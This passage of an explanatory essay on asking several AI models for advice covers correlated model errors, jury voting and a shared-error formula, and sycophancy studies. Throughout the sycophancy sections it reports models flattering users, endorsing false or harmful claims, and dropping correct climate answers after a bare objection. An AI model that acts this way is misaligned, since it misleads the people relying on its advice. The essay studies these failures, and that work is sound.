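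Such a signal can be tested by how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would do this half the time. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scoring answers by how improbable the second model rated them did it 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. A model's own uncertainty gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong. The second model's advantage was less consistent on trivia questions. The models were small, and chatbots do not normally show users these probabilities. But having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers detected errors even better, though it was slower and more expensive.

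A model's agreement with itself is a poorer guide to whether its answer is right. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, graduate students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

The strongest case for consulting separate models comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared repeated sampling of one model with a "jury" of four: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every problem once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer counted as the jury's. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the jury solved 70% of the problems, while taking the most common of 32 answers from one model solved 43%. The difference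 is only 8 of 30 problems, but the jury also did better on larger sets of olympiad mathematics and graduate science problems.

Part of the jury's advantage could have come from having better members, so Liu also compared panels whose members were equally accurate. Panels of different models still beat panels of copies of one model by 12 to 17 percentage points on the AIME.

### Why mathematics and forecasting give different results

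Liu's result seems to conflict with the low effective numbers in the table. The jurors were not unusually independent. Models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, so by the usual formula four jurors were equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. The results seem to conflict because the correlation doesn't measure whether models that fail together also give the same wrong answer.

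If two models both get a yes/no question wrong, they must give the same answer. In the example of 100 questions, both models fail on 12. If these are yes/no questions, the models agree on all 12 failures, so comparing their answers exposes only 8 of the first model's 20 mistakes. If the questions have hundreds of possible answers and the two wrong answers match on only 1 of the 12, the comparison exposes 19. The error correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

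Liu gives a formula for the errors that no comparison of answers can expose, because every model gives the same wrong one. Liu calls their share of all questions the shared-error floor. It depends on four quantities: the number of models M, their average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and s, the probability that a model that is wrong gives the particular wrong answer to which the others are also drawn. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the formula is:

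floor = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

The product of the bracketed terms is the probability that all M models are wrong. This holds if question difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and models err independently on questions of the same difficulty. The factor sᴹ is the probability that, when all M models are wrong, they all give the shared answer.

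For three models with a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733 = 0.088. On a yes/no question s must be 1, so all three give the same wrong answer 8.8% of the time. That rate falls to 1.1% if s is 0.5 and to below 0.1% if s is 0.2. The correlation is the same in each case, but when s is 0.2 nearly all the shared errors show up as disagreement.

Measured floors broadly fit this account. The four jurors never agreed on a wrong answer to the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They agreed on a wrong answer to 0.4% of a larger set of competition problems and to 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. But the floor was higher on olympiad mathematics (4.0%) than on graduate science (3.0%), so the divide is not simply between mathematics and other subjects.

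A low floor can also mislead, because it is a share of all questions rather than of the unanimous answers a user sees. In graduate science, the jurors were right on only 77% of the questions where they were unanimous, but the floor was still 3% because they were unanimous on only about one question in eight. Liu traced several of these errors to a shared convention, such as reporting a result in the unit that textbooks normally use when the question required another.

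Models can make the same mistakes even when a question has many possible answers. They still made matching errors with ten options on MMLU-Pro and the Hugging Face leaderboard, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Their errors were also strongly correlated on rough numerical estimates, which have no fixed options. Estimates can differ and still be wrong in the same direction, perhaps in this case because the models had learned the same wrong facts.

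A shared bias has the same effect on questions of judgement. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models chose from five diagnoses, such as a careless slip or a misunderstood concept, and a sixth label for excerpts with too little information. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses agreed by two human experts. The models too often diagnosed a misunderstood concept, including where the transcript did not support any diagnosis.

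The experts are an uncertain standard, however. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement with each other was 0.59, about the same as the models' agreement with the final human answers. All three models had also received the same instructions and worked examples, which would tend to make them agree. Still, the models converged on an interpretation that the experts often rejected, and a user who saw only the models' answers would have had no sign that these cases were disputed.

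### Whether difficult questions explain the overlap

Models can get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and has a 40% chance of getting each hard question wrong, independently of the others. Each model is right 80% of the time. Two models are both wrong on 16% of the hard questions, or 8% of the whole test, which is twice the 4% you would expect from their overall accuracy alone. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, although on any given question neither model's mistake makes the other's more likely.

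Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that claims of excess agreement depend on the baseline. They reanalysed the two leaderboards from the leaderboard study, which Garg co-wrote. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. When the baseline accounted for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

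But the estimates of difficulty came from the same models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these appeared almost independent, because the method treated any question they all missed as a hard one. When the researchers added other companies' models, some of those questions proved hard mainly for OpenAI's, and the excess agreement returned. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. An analyst therefore has to justify what the baseline may explain before drawing conclusions from the remaining agreement.

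This objection does not explain all of the overlap. The Hugging Face models cluster by developer and model family, and differences in accuracy or subject knowledge do not account for the clusters. Jo and colleagues accept this as evidence of real similarity. They leave the question open for HELM, because its models may be too alike for the analysis to reveal what they have in common.

Other researchers have tried to measure difficulty using information from outside the panel. Kohli used the amount of disagreement among the human judges, which explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of smaller models, and accounting for these barely changed the correlation between the leading models. This is a weak test, because the smaller models' errors overlapped little with the leading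 models' errors (a correlation of 0.07) and so are a poor guide to what is hard for the leading models.

For a user, the objection changes the explanation for shared mistakes more than the risk they pose. Three models that all miss a hard question mislead the user just as much as three that have learned the same falsehood. Jo and colleagues' method even counts a tempting wrong option as a form of difficulty, and tempting wrong options make a panel unanimously wrong. But if difficulty causes most of the overlap, adding another company's model will help little, and unanimity is least reliable on the hardest questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight generated answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13–22% of the time on three standard tests and 79% of the time on a test for experts.

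### What a user can infer

Agreement is most informative when a question has one exact answer and many possible wrong ones. On 500 competition problems, Liu's four models all gave the same answer on 85%, and were right on 99.5% of those. Agreement on code is similarly informative if the user compares what the programs do. When all the models' programs behaved identically, they passed further tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when the models were split.

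Agreement among models on factual questions in specialist fields justifies more confidence, but important answers still need checking. One way to check is to ask the models again with evidence against their answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, this reversed 14–27% of the wrong unanimous answers on the standard tests and only 3–6% of the right ones. An answer that changes is therefore suspect, but the check missed most of the wrong answers.

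On yes/no questions, including forecasts and requests to approve a plan, three matching answers may be little better evidence than one. The restaurant owner could have learned more by asking each model to calculate how far her monthly income would fall short of the repayments. Three identical figures would have been good evidence that the arithmetic was right, though not that the income she had entered was realistic.

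When a question has no single correct answer, agreement among models mostly shows what they recommend by default. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. When Collier asked what to study, 90% of the answers were computer science. When the question was where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named an investment chose an index fund. The models had no information about the person asking, so their agreement could not show that the advice suited that person. Collier found that the answers changed when the models were given specific details about the user's situation.

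Disagreement is easier to interpret on questions with one correct answer, where at least one model must be wrong, than on questions of taste or judgement, where both answers may be reasonable. When there is one correct answer, shared errors make disagreement rarer but hardly weaken it as a warning. In the example of 100 questions, each model is right 80% of the time. When the second model agrees with the first, the chance that the first is right rises to 89%, or to 96% if their errors are independent. When the second disagrees, that chance falls to 42%, or to 48% with independent errors.

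## Agreeable answers and whether people choose them

Two models can give the same wrong answer because they learned from similar text or because the same person is asking. The restaurant owner writes every prompt herself, so if her wording shows how much she wants the second branch, all three models see this, and their approval may reflect her hopes more than the restaurant's accounts.

### How a user's wish reaches every model

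The most direct route to an agreeable answer is the wording of the question. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) took 30 decision tasks from economics and neighbouring fields and wrote two opening messages for each, which described the same decision but stated opposite leanings. In one task, the user has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. One message says the user is leaning towards sending a substantial amount, and the other towards sending little or nothing.

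The user's leaning changed the replies of both models in the experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The researchers estimated that the models raised a given argument about 31% of the time when it supported the user's leaning and about 20% of the time when it opposed it. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same 60 messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, each model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A user who states a leaning will therefore get similarly one-sided answers whichever company's model she uses. The researchers asked for replies of about two sentences, which leave little room for both sides, so longer answers may be more balanced.

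Models also agree more readily when the user seems unwilling to hear objections. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each making a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. An automated grader recorded how often 14 models showed "inappropriate agreement", meaning they endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. The average rate was 34% when the message suggested that the user was closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed receptive.

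Pasting one model's answer into another can also pass on the user's wish for a particular answer. One diary-keeper in Pyo and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT's output to Gemini and asked for evidence supporting it, which is close to asking for agreement. If the restaurant owner asks a fourth model to improve the third model's draft loan application, she is no longer asking whether to borrow at all. The fourth model may polish the draft without considering that question, on which the first two refused her.

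Stored personal information is harder for the user to notice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested its effect by placing a one-paragraph profile of the invented user directly before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference. A long earlier conversation with personal content added about 2 points, even when it came from a different invented user. An equally long conversation about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced agreement.

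The users were synthetic, and a real chatbot's memory may be patchier than the tidy profiles in the experiment, but the result fits Brooks's experience with a fresh chat. The choice of adviser also matters. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, a far wider spread than the effect of the profile on any one model.

### What happens when the user objects

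A user who gets an unwelcome answer can object to it instead of opening another chatbot. UNESCO and University College London tested such objections for their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes the test. Researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by citing fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some agreed with falsehoods, for example by denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

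About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, with no credential or argument offered. The figure excludes every answer that survived all three challenges, so it does not mean that models abandoned eight in ten of their correct answers.

Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report gives no results by model for this test. He therefore ran a small version of it on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change and the same three kinds of pressure. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five Illingworth had told it that he was a climate scientist. The 27 conversations are too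 few to rank the products, but they suggest that some widely used chatbots resist a bare objection better than the UNESCO figures might imply.

Objecting only to unwelcome answers has the same effect as answer-shopping, even if the user never leaves the first chat. Suppose a model wrongly approves 20% of bad plans, and an objection turns a quarter of its refusals into approvals. A user who objects to every refusal and accepts every approval gets approval for 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of bad plans. The leading question in the earlier example produced the same rate, and there even a majority of three models approved more bad plans than one model asked neutrally.

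A model should change its answer when the user supplies a fact that the model lacked. The UNESCO researchers challenged only correct answers and offered nothing true against them, so every reversal was a mistake, and the test could not show how often an objection corrects a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* gave a more favourable picture of objections, because the evidence its researchers presented to models reversed wrong medical answers more often than right ones. A reversal in reply to "I don't think that's right" is not based on any such evidence.

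### How often models take the user's side

Unlike questions about climate science, questions about how someone has treated a friend or neighbour often have no right answer to check a model against, so researchers have compared models with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception, illegality or other harm. One user asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins.

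The technology news site The Decoder reproduces the study's chart of results for each model. People approved of 39% of the actions, while the models' approval rates ranged from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for a Llama model, which is 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The 49% in the summary probably means percentage points or covers a wider set of questions, because a rate 49% higher than 39% would be only 58%.

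These rates weaken even the strictest rule for using a panel, which is to act only when every model approves. If three models each independently approved 77% of actions, the lowest rate in the chart, all three would approve 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 46% of the time. A user following this rule would still get approval more often than someone who asked a single person, and correlated answers would raise the figure further. People can be too harsh, so their lower approval rate doesn't show that they are right. But a panel of models that all lean towards the user can't replace an adviser without that bias.

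In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues also found that one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the comparison model was set up to be the opposite of sycophantic. The result shows that the two kinds of adviser affect people differently, but not whether a sycophantic model leaves people worse off than no AI advice.

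### Whether the raters are to blame

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings and found only partial support for the explanation that models flatter users because raters reward agreement. One collection came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask two models, usually different ones, the same question and vote for the better answer. These voters do much the same thing as a user who chooses between two chatbots' answers.

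In 52% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% and the less agreeable one in 20%. When the answers differed, voters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. The share was also 59% in HH-RLHF, a dataset for which Anthropic asked paid workers to pick the more helpful reply. It was only 52% in Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

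Much of this preference for agreeable answers was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. More troublingly, when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people chose the less agreeable answer more often, by 2 points. The preference for agreeable answers also grew with the stakes on Chatbot Arena but shrank with them in HH-RLHF. Who votes and what instructions they receive seem to matter as much as any general preference for agreement.

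A model trained on sound ratings could still learn to agree with false claims. If most of the claims in a collection are true, raters will often be right to reward agreement, and the model may learn that agreement itself earns the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the three collections, so they could not test this.

They did test another route, in which a model learns from another model's grades. They had Claude Opus write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained under 20 such rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% under rules that rewarded the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked those 20 qualities because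 the qualities seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 picked at random had no consistent effect. Reasonable-sounding goals can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the effect here was modest.

### Picking the adviser that understands

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with a problem of their own would pick the agreeable adviser, which votes on a website don't show. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 500 US adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it with three chatbots labelled A, B and C. All three ran on GPT-4o and used the same tone, but followed different instructions about the user's views. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed them, the neutral one took no side, and the challenging one looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. The researchers ran the neutral chatbot's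 answers through the model again to remove any leftover praise.

Participants had three exchanges with each of three chatbots, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor which chatbot came first had a detectable effect on this result.

Participants who chose the sycophantic chatbot gave reasons that had more to do with the conversation than the advice. They were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to call it the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often cited objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot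 above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but found no clear difference in the information the two provided.

A longer experiment suggests that people may also take their decisions to the chatbot whose company they prefer, so the preference may not be harmless. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral or challenging one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral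 chatbot (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale).

Friends and family are an important check for someone who consults several models, because they know things about her that she has not typed into a prompt. Agreeable models could weaken that check without directly changing any opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to admit they might be wrong. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other party in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This seems milder than Cheng and colleagues' result, perhaps because a neutral chatbot is a less extreme comparison.

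### When agreeable advice moderates a decision

Conlon and Schwardmann measured what people decided after the conversation. Each of their 1,510 US participants completed ten of the 30 tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, forecasting a company's earnings or choosing how much to give to a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect what the participant earned. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes first. The chatbot was either ordinary or given an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

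The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It flattered participants, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported what they already wanted to do. Yet people moved away from their initial leaning. Those who leaned towards the higher of two options ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and those who leaned towards the lower option ended up 0.10 higher. Here a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices on a task normally vary. Without a chat, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

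The most likely explanation is the other 38% of the arguments. Someone who leans one way has probably already thought of the reasons for that view and is more likely to have missed the reasons against it. A few opposing points can then influence them more than a larger number of familiar ones. The conversation also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Questions of taste or morality had no correct answer to compare against, and a choice nearer the middle is not necessarily better.

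The estimate pointed towards moderation in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was statistically significant in only 10. The only borderline result in the other direction was for how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

Results from the more sycophantic version show that participants were susceptible to flattery. Supporting arguments made up 77% of what it raised, and the moderating effect disappeared, leaving people who talked to it about as far apart as people who had no chat. It also seemed to make people more certain of their decisions while reducing errors less than the ordinary version did, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. Greater sycophancy thus removed most of the advice's benefit but did not make people more extreme.

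Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most (85%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% also predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people further apart. Only six correctly predicted both that it would bring people closer together and that sycophancy would work against this effect. The survey shows that even experts can easily assume a flattering tone will change people's decisions.

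Participants also liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. On average, about 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again, and those who used the more sycophantic version were 1.5 percentage points less likely to, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Changing the model from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 had more than three times as large an effect on that choice. These results are good evidence that people did not crave extra flattery, but weak evidence that they would avoid it.

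The ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about two-thirds of the 54 other models it was compared with, and the version with the extra instruction was more sycophantic than all of them. Sycophancy showed no clear trend among models released since 2024. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than less frequent users did, so the effect was not limited to people new to chatbots.

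### Advisers who share the user's values but not the decision

A recommendation can disappoint a user and still appeal to her values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such advice. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a standard values questionnaire, then presented each with eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers.

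In one dilemma, participants had to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. If a participant ranked caring for others above achievement in the questionnaire, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that fit her values. One adviser told her to go because being present shows care. Another told her to go because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home because caring for a friend over the long term also means not overextending herself.

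Participants read all three replies and chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision of their own. They most often chose the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices), followed by the one that matched both their decision and their values (31%) and the one that matched only their decision (29%). Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it is based on something they care about.

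The same numbers also fit a less flattering explanation, that participants simply picked an adviser whose recommendation they liked. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, and together they received 60% of the choices. Participants would have produced nearly the same split if they chose this way and preferred the option the questionnaire had not predicted 40% of the time. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from people's values, not from a stated wish, so the 40% doesn't show that participants wanted someone to contradict them. It does show that people don't always choose an adviser that matches their measured values and recommends the decision those values seem to imply.

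The preference for the adviser with shared values and the opposite decision weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. In the dilemmas, where participants could judge the advisers' replies, that adviser had led the fully matching one by 8 percentage points. In the new tasks, where they chose without seeing any recommendations, the balance shifted by 13 points towards the fully matching adviser, and no adviser was reliably ahead. Participants could also now decline all three, which they did in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Because several things changed at once, the experiment can't show which of them weakened the preference.

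### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments compared different things and asked people different questions about them.

| Experiment | Subject of the advice | Advisers compared | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The participant's own personal situation | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Which to go on talking to | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
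| Conlon and Schwardmann | Set tasks, most with money at stake | Ordinary and more sycophantic | Whether to use the same one again | The more sycophantic one lost by 1.5 points |
| Park and colleagues | Written dilemmas about conflicting values | Matching in decision, values or both | Which to ask about a similar dilemma | 40% chose shared values with the opposite decision |

Differences in the degree of sycophancy explain much of the conflict between Ibrahim and colleagues' result and Conlon and Schwardmann's. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economic tasks, the ordinary chatbot already flattered people and took their side, so participants were in effect comparing a lot of agreement with even more. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one whose agreeableness they had removed. People may well want some agreement and tire of more, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Neither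 study offered the full range of agreement on a single topic, so an experiment that did would be a better test.

The subject probably matters too. A person describing a quarrel with her sister may want understanding as much as a solution, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants gave that reason for choosing the sycophantic chatbot. Someone forecasting earnings for a bonus has more use for the right number. The restaurant owner's question falls between the two, since she can calculate the cost of the loan, but the second branch may also be a long-held ambition. She might well value the third model's enthusiasm because it makes her feel understood, while believing she chose the model for its financial advice.

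The wording of the choice leaves another gap, because people can enjoy talking to one adviser and follow another. Only Conlon and Schwardmann observed actual decisions, and their result is the most reassuring of the three. But their participants discussed each task with a single chatbot that they could not replace, so they had little choice but to read its opposing arguments. A user with three chatbots open can drop the one that raises an awkward point, and may then lose the moderating effect of ordinary advice. None of the three experiments let people keep asking until they were satisfied, so none measured answer-shopping.

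### When people stop asking

An answer-shopper stops at the first approval, so she never sees what the remaining models would have answered. In the earlier example with independent models, each wrongly approves 20% of bad plans. When the first model approves a bad plan, at least one of the other two would refuse in 96% of cases, and both would refuse in 64%. If the models share a single draw half the time, those figures fall to 48% and 32%. A user who decided beforehand to ask all three would see these refusals.

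People can stop seeking advice early even when they aren't shopping for an agreeable answer. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 participants discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both differences were small (about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation, respectively), and the researchers did not record whether anyone later had the conversation. Still, agreement seems to make people feel less need for a second opinion just when one would be most useful. The extra certainty that people gained from Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot could have the same effect.

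Some evidence suggests that people don't turn to AI mainly for confirmation. Before some of their decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could say whether they would rather discuss the present task with the chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. They were keener to discuss complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less keen to discuss moral ones. If anything, they asked for advice on the tasks where it moderated their choices more. But they were deciding whether to begin a conversation, before any adviser had told them something unwelcome, whereas the restaurant owner had already received two refusals when she opened the third chat.

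The number of models a person consults is a poor sign of whether she is shopping for approval. If each independent model approves 20% of bad plans, a user who insists on approval for one will need to consult five models on average. If each approves 40%, she will need only 2.5, and at 77%, the rate for the least affirming model in Cheng and colleagues' chart, she would need 1.3. The more agreeable the models are, the fewer she consults, because the first is more likely to approve.

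## What people do when their advisers conflict

The restaurant owner got two refusals before her approval, and the three answers could not all be right. Psychologists were studying how people handle conflicting advice long before chatbots existed, usually by showing participants other people's answers to questions with a known solution. Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI advisers that disagree.

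### First answer, advice, final answer

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees what one or more advisers answered, and then gives a final answer. The first answer lets researchers distinguish participants who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces the design to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley.

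When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the participant moved. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, defines the weight of advice as:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

In Yaniv's sample question, a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser guesses 1830. If the participant then answers 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she split the difference.

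People can't move partway towards an adviser's answer on a yes/no question, so researchers count how often they switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Researchers need both figures because someone who always follows advice accepts the bad along with the good. They call following wrong advice overreliance, especially when the person's own first answer was right.

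### How far people move towards advice

Yaniv asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, then showed them another student's guess for each and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less weight than their own answers. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the students, with an average error of 50 years against 56, so the students had no good reason to discount the advice.

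Even so, the advice cut the students' average error by a fifth, to 45 years. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight on the advice would have been 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave it. Adding that extra weight each time would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%, so most of the benefit came from giving the second estimate any weight at all.

In a second experiment with 48 people, the better-informed half gave less weight to advice that was further from their own answer. The weight was 0.33 for the nearest advice and 0.17 for the furthest. Distant advice may well come from a poor adviser, but only distant advice could correct a large mistake.

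In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer generated advice by raising or lowering each participant's own answer by a fixed number of years, so that half the advice pointed away from the truth. Participants gave this advice an average weight of about 0.3, similar to the weight the students had given to genuine guesses, and their accuracy barely improved. They gave slightly more weight to the advice that pointed toward the truth.

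Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note that people give their advisers' opinions about the same combined weight whether they have two, four or eight advisers. If the person and the advisers were all equally reliable, two advisers should get two-thirds of the total weight and eight should get eight-ninths.

People also choose which opinions to use. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed 170 students two, four or eight other students' guesses about historical dates. The students relied on the guesses closest to their own and largely ignored those furthest away, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call "egocentric trimming". Dropping outliers can improve accuracy, but only if they are far from the group's consensus, not just from one's own opinion.

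Egocentric trimming resembles answer-shopping, although these students earned a bonus for accuracy and had no reason to want a particular date. The restaurant owner had a strong reason to want one answer, so she was probably even more inclined to ignore the models that disagreed with her.

Yaniv suggests that people favour their own answers because they know their own reasons and can't see the adviser's. If so, AI models that explain themselves at length should have more influence than models that give only a number. But *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this explanation against another, that people think they are better than others, and found that neither adequately explained why people favour their own answers.

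### Choosing one estimate when an average would be better

The average weight of 0.27 is misleading in one respect, because few of Yaniv's students moved about a quarter of the way each time. They gave the two answers roughly equal weight in only 20% of 450 trials. They stayed close to their own answer in 58% and moved most or all of the way to the adviser's in 22%, so they were often in effect choosing one answer and discarding the other.

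In the Suez Canal question, choosing one guess instead of averaging the two leads to a much larger error. The canal opened in 1869, so the guess of 1905 is 36 years too late and the guess of 1830 is 39 years too early. Their average, 1867.5, is only 1.5 years too early.

Averaging two guesses cancels some of their error when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. When they fall on the same side, the error of the average is halfway between the two errors, the same as picking one at random would give in the long run. Averaging is therefore never worse than a random choice and is often much better. Choosing is better only if people can identify the more accurate adviser often enough to make up for the lost cancellation.

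People are more willing to average two estimates when neither is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's, even though they got identical feedback about past accuracy. A user who asks several models before forming a view may therefore combine their estimates more evenly than one who has already made up her mind.

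*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that people are generally reluctant to average opinions and would rather rely on an expert. It proposes averaging the opinions of a small selected group as a compromise. In four studies, this did at least as well as averaging everyone's opinions under a wide range of conditions, and people were willing to do it.

Averaging AI estimates may cancel out less error, because models often err in the same direction, like the three forecasters that all overestimated the chance of "yes". The restaurant owner can't average two refusals and an approval, but she could ask each model how much the second branch is likely to earn in a month and average those figures.

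### Confidence from advisers who echo the user

People can also gain confidence from uninformative agreement. In an experiment reported in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in various foods, saw three other people's estimates and could then revise their own. On half the trials, the researchers drew the three estimates at random from a pool of 100. On the other half, they chose from the estimates closest to the participant's first answer. The researchers told participants on screen which method they had used.

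According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, advice made participants more confident only when the researchers had selected it to be close to the participants' initial answers. After such advice, participants bet on the accuracy of their final answers 58% of the time, compared with 42% after random advice. Yet Yaniv and colleagues found that these more confident answers were less accurate.

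When advisers are selected because their opinions are close to a particular answer, their agreement can't confirm that answer, since one could find support for almost any answer this way. The participants knew how the advisers had been selected and still became more confident.

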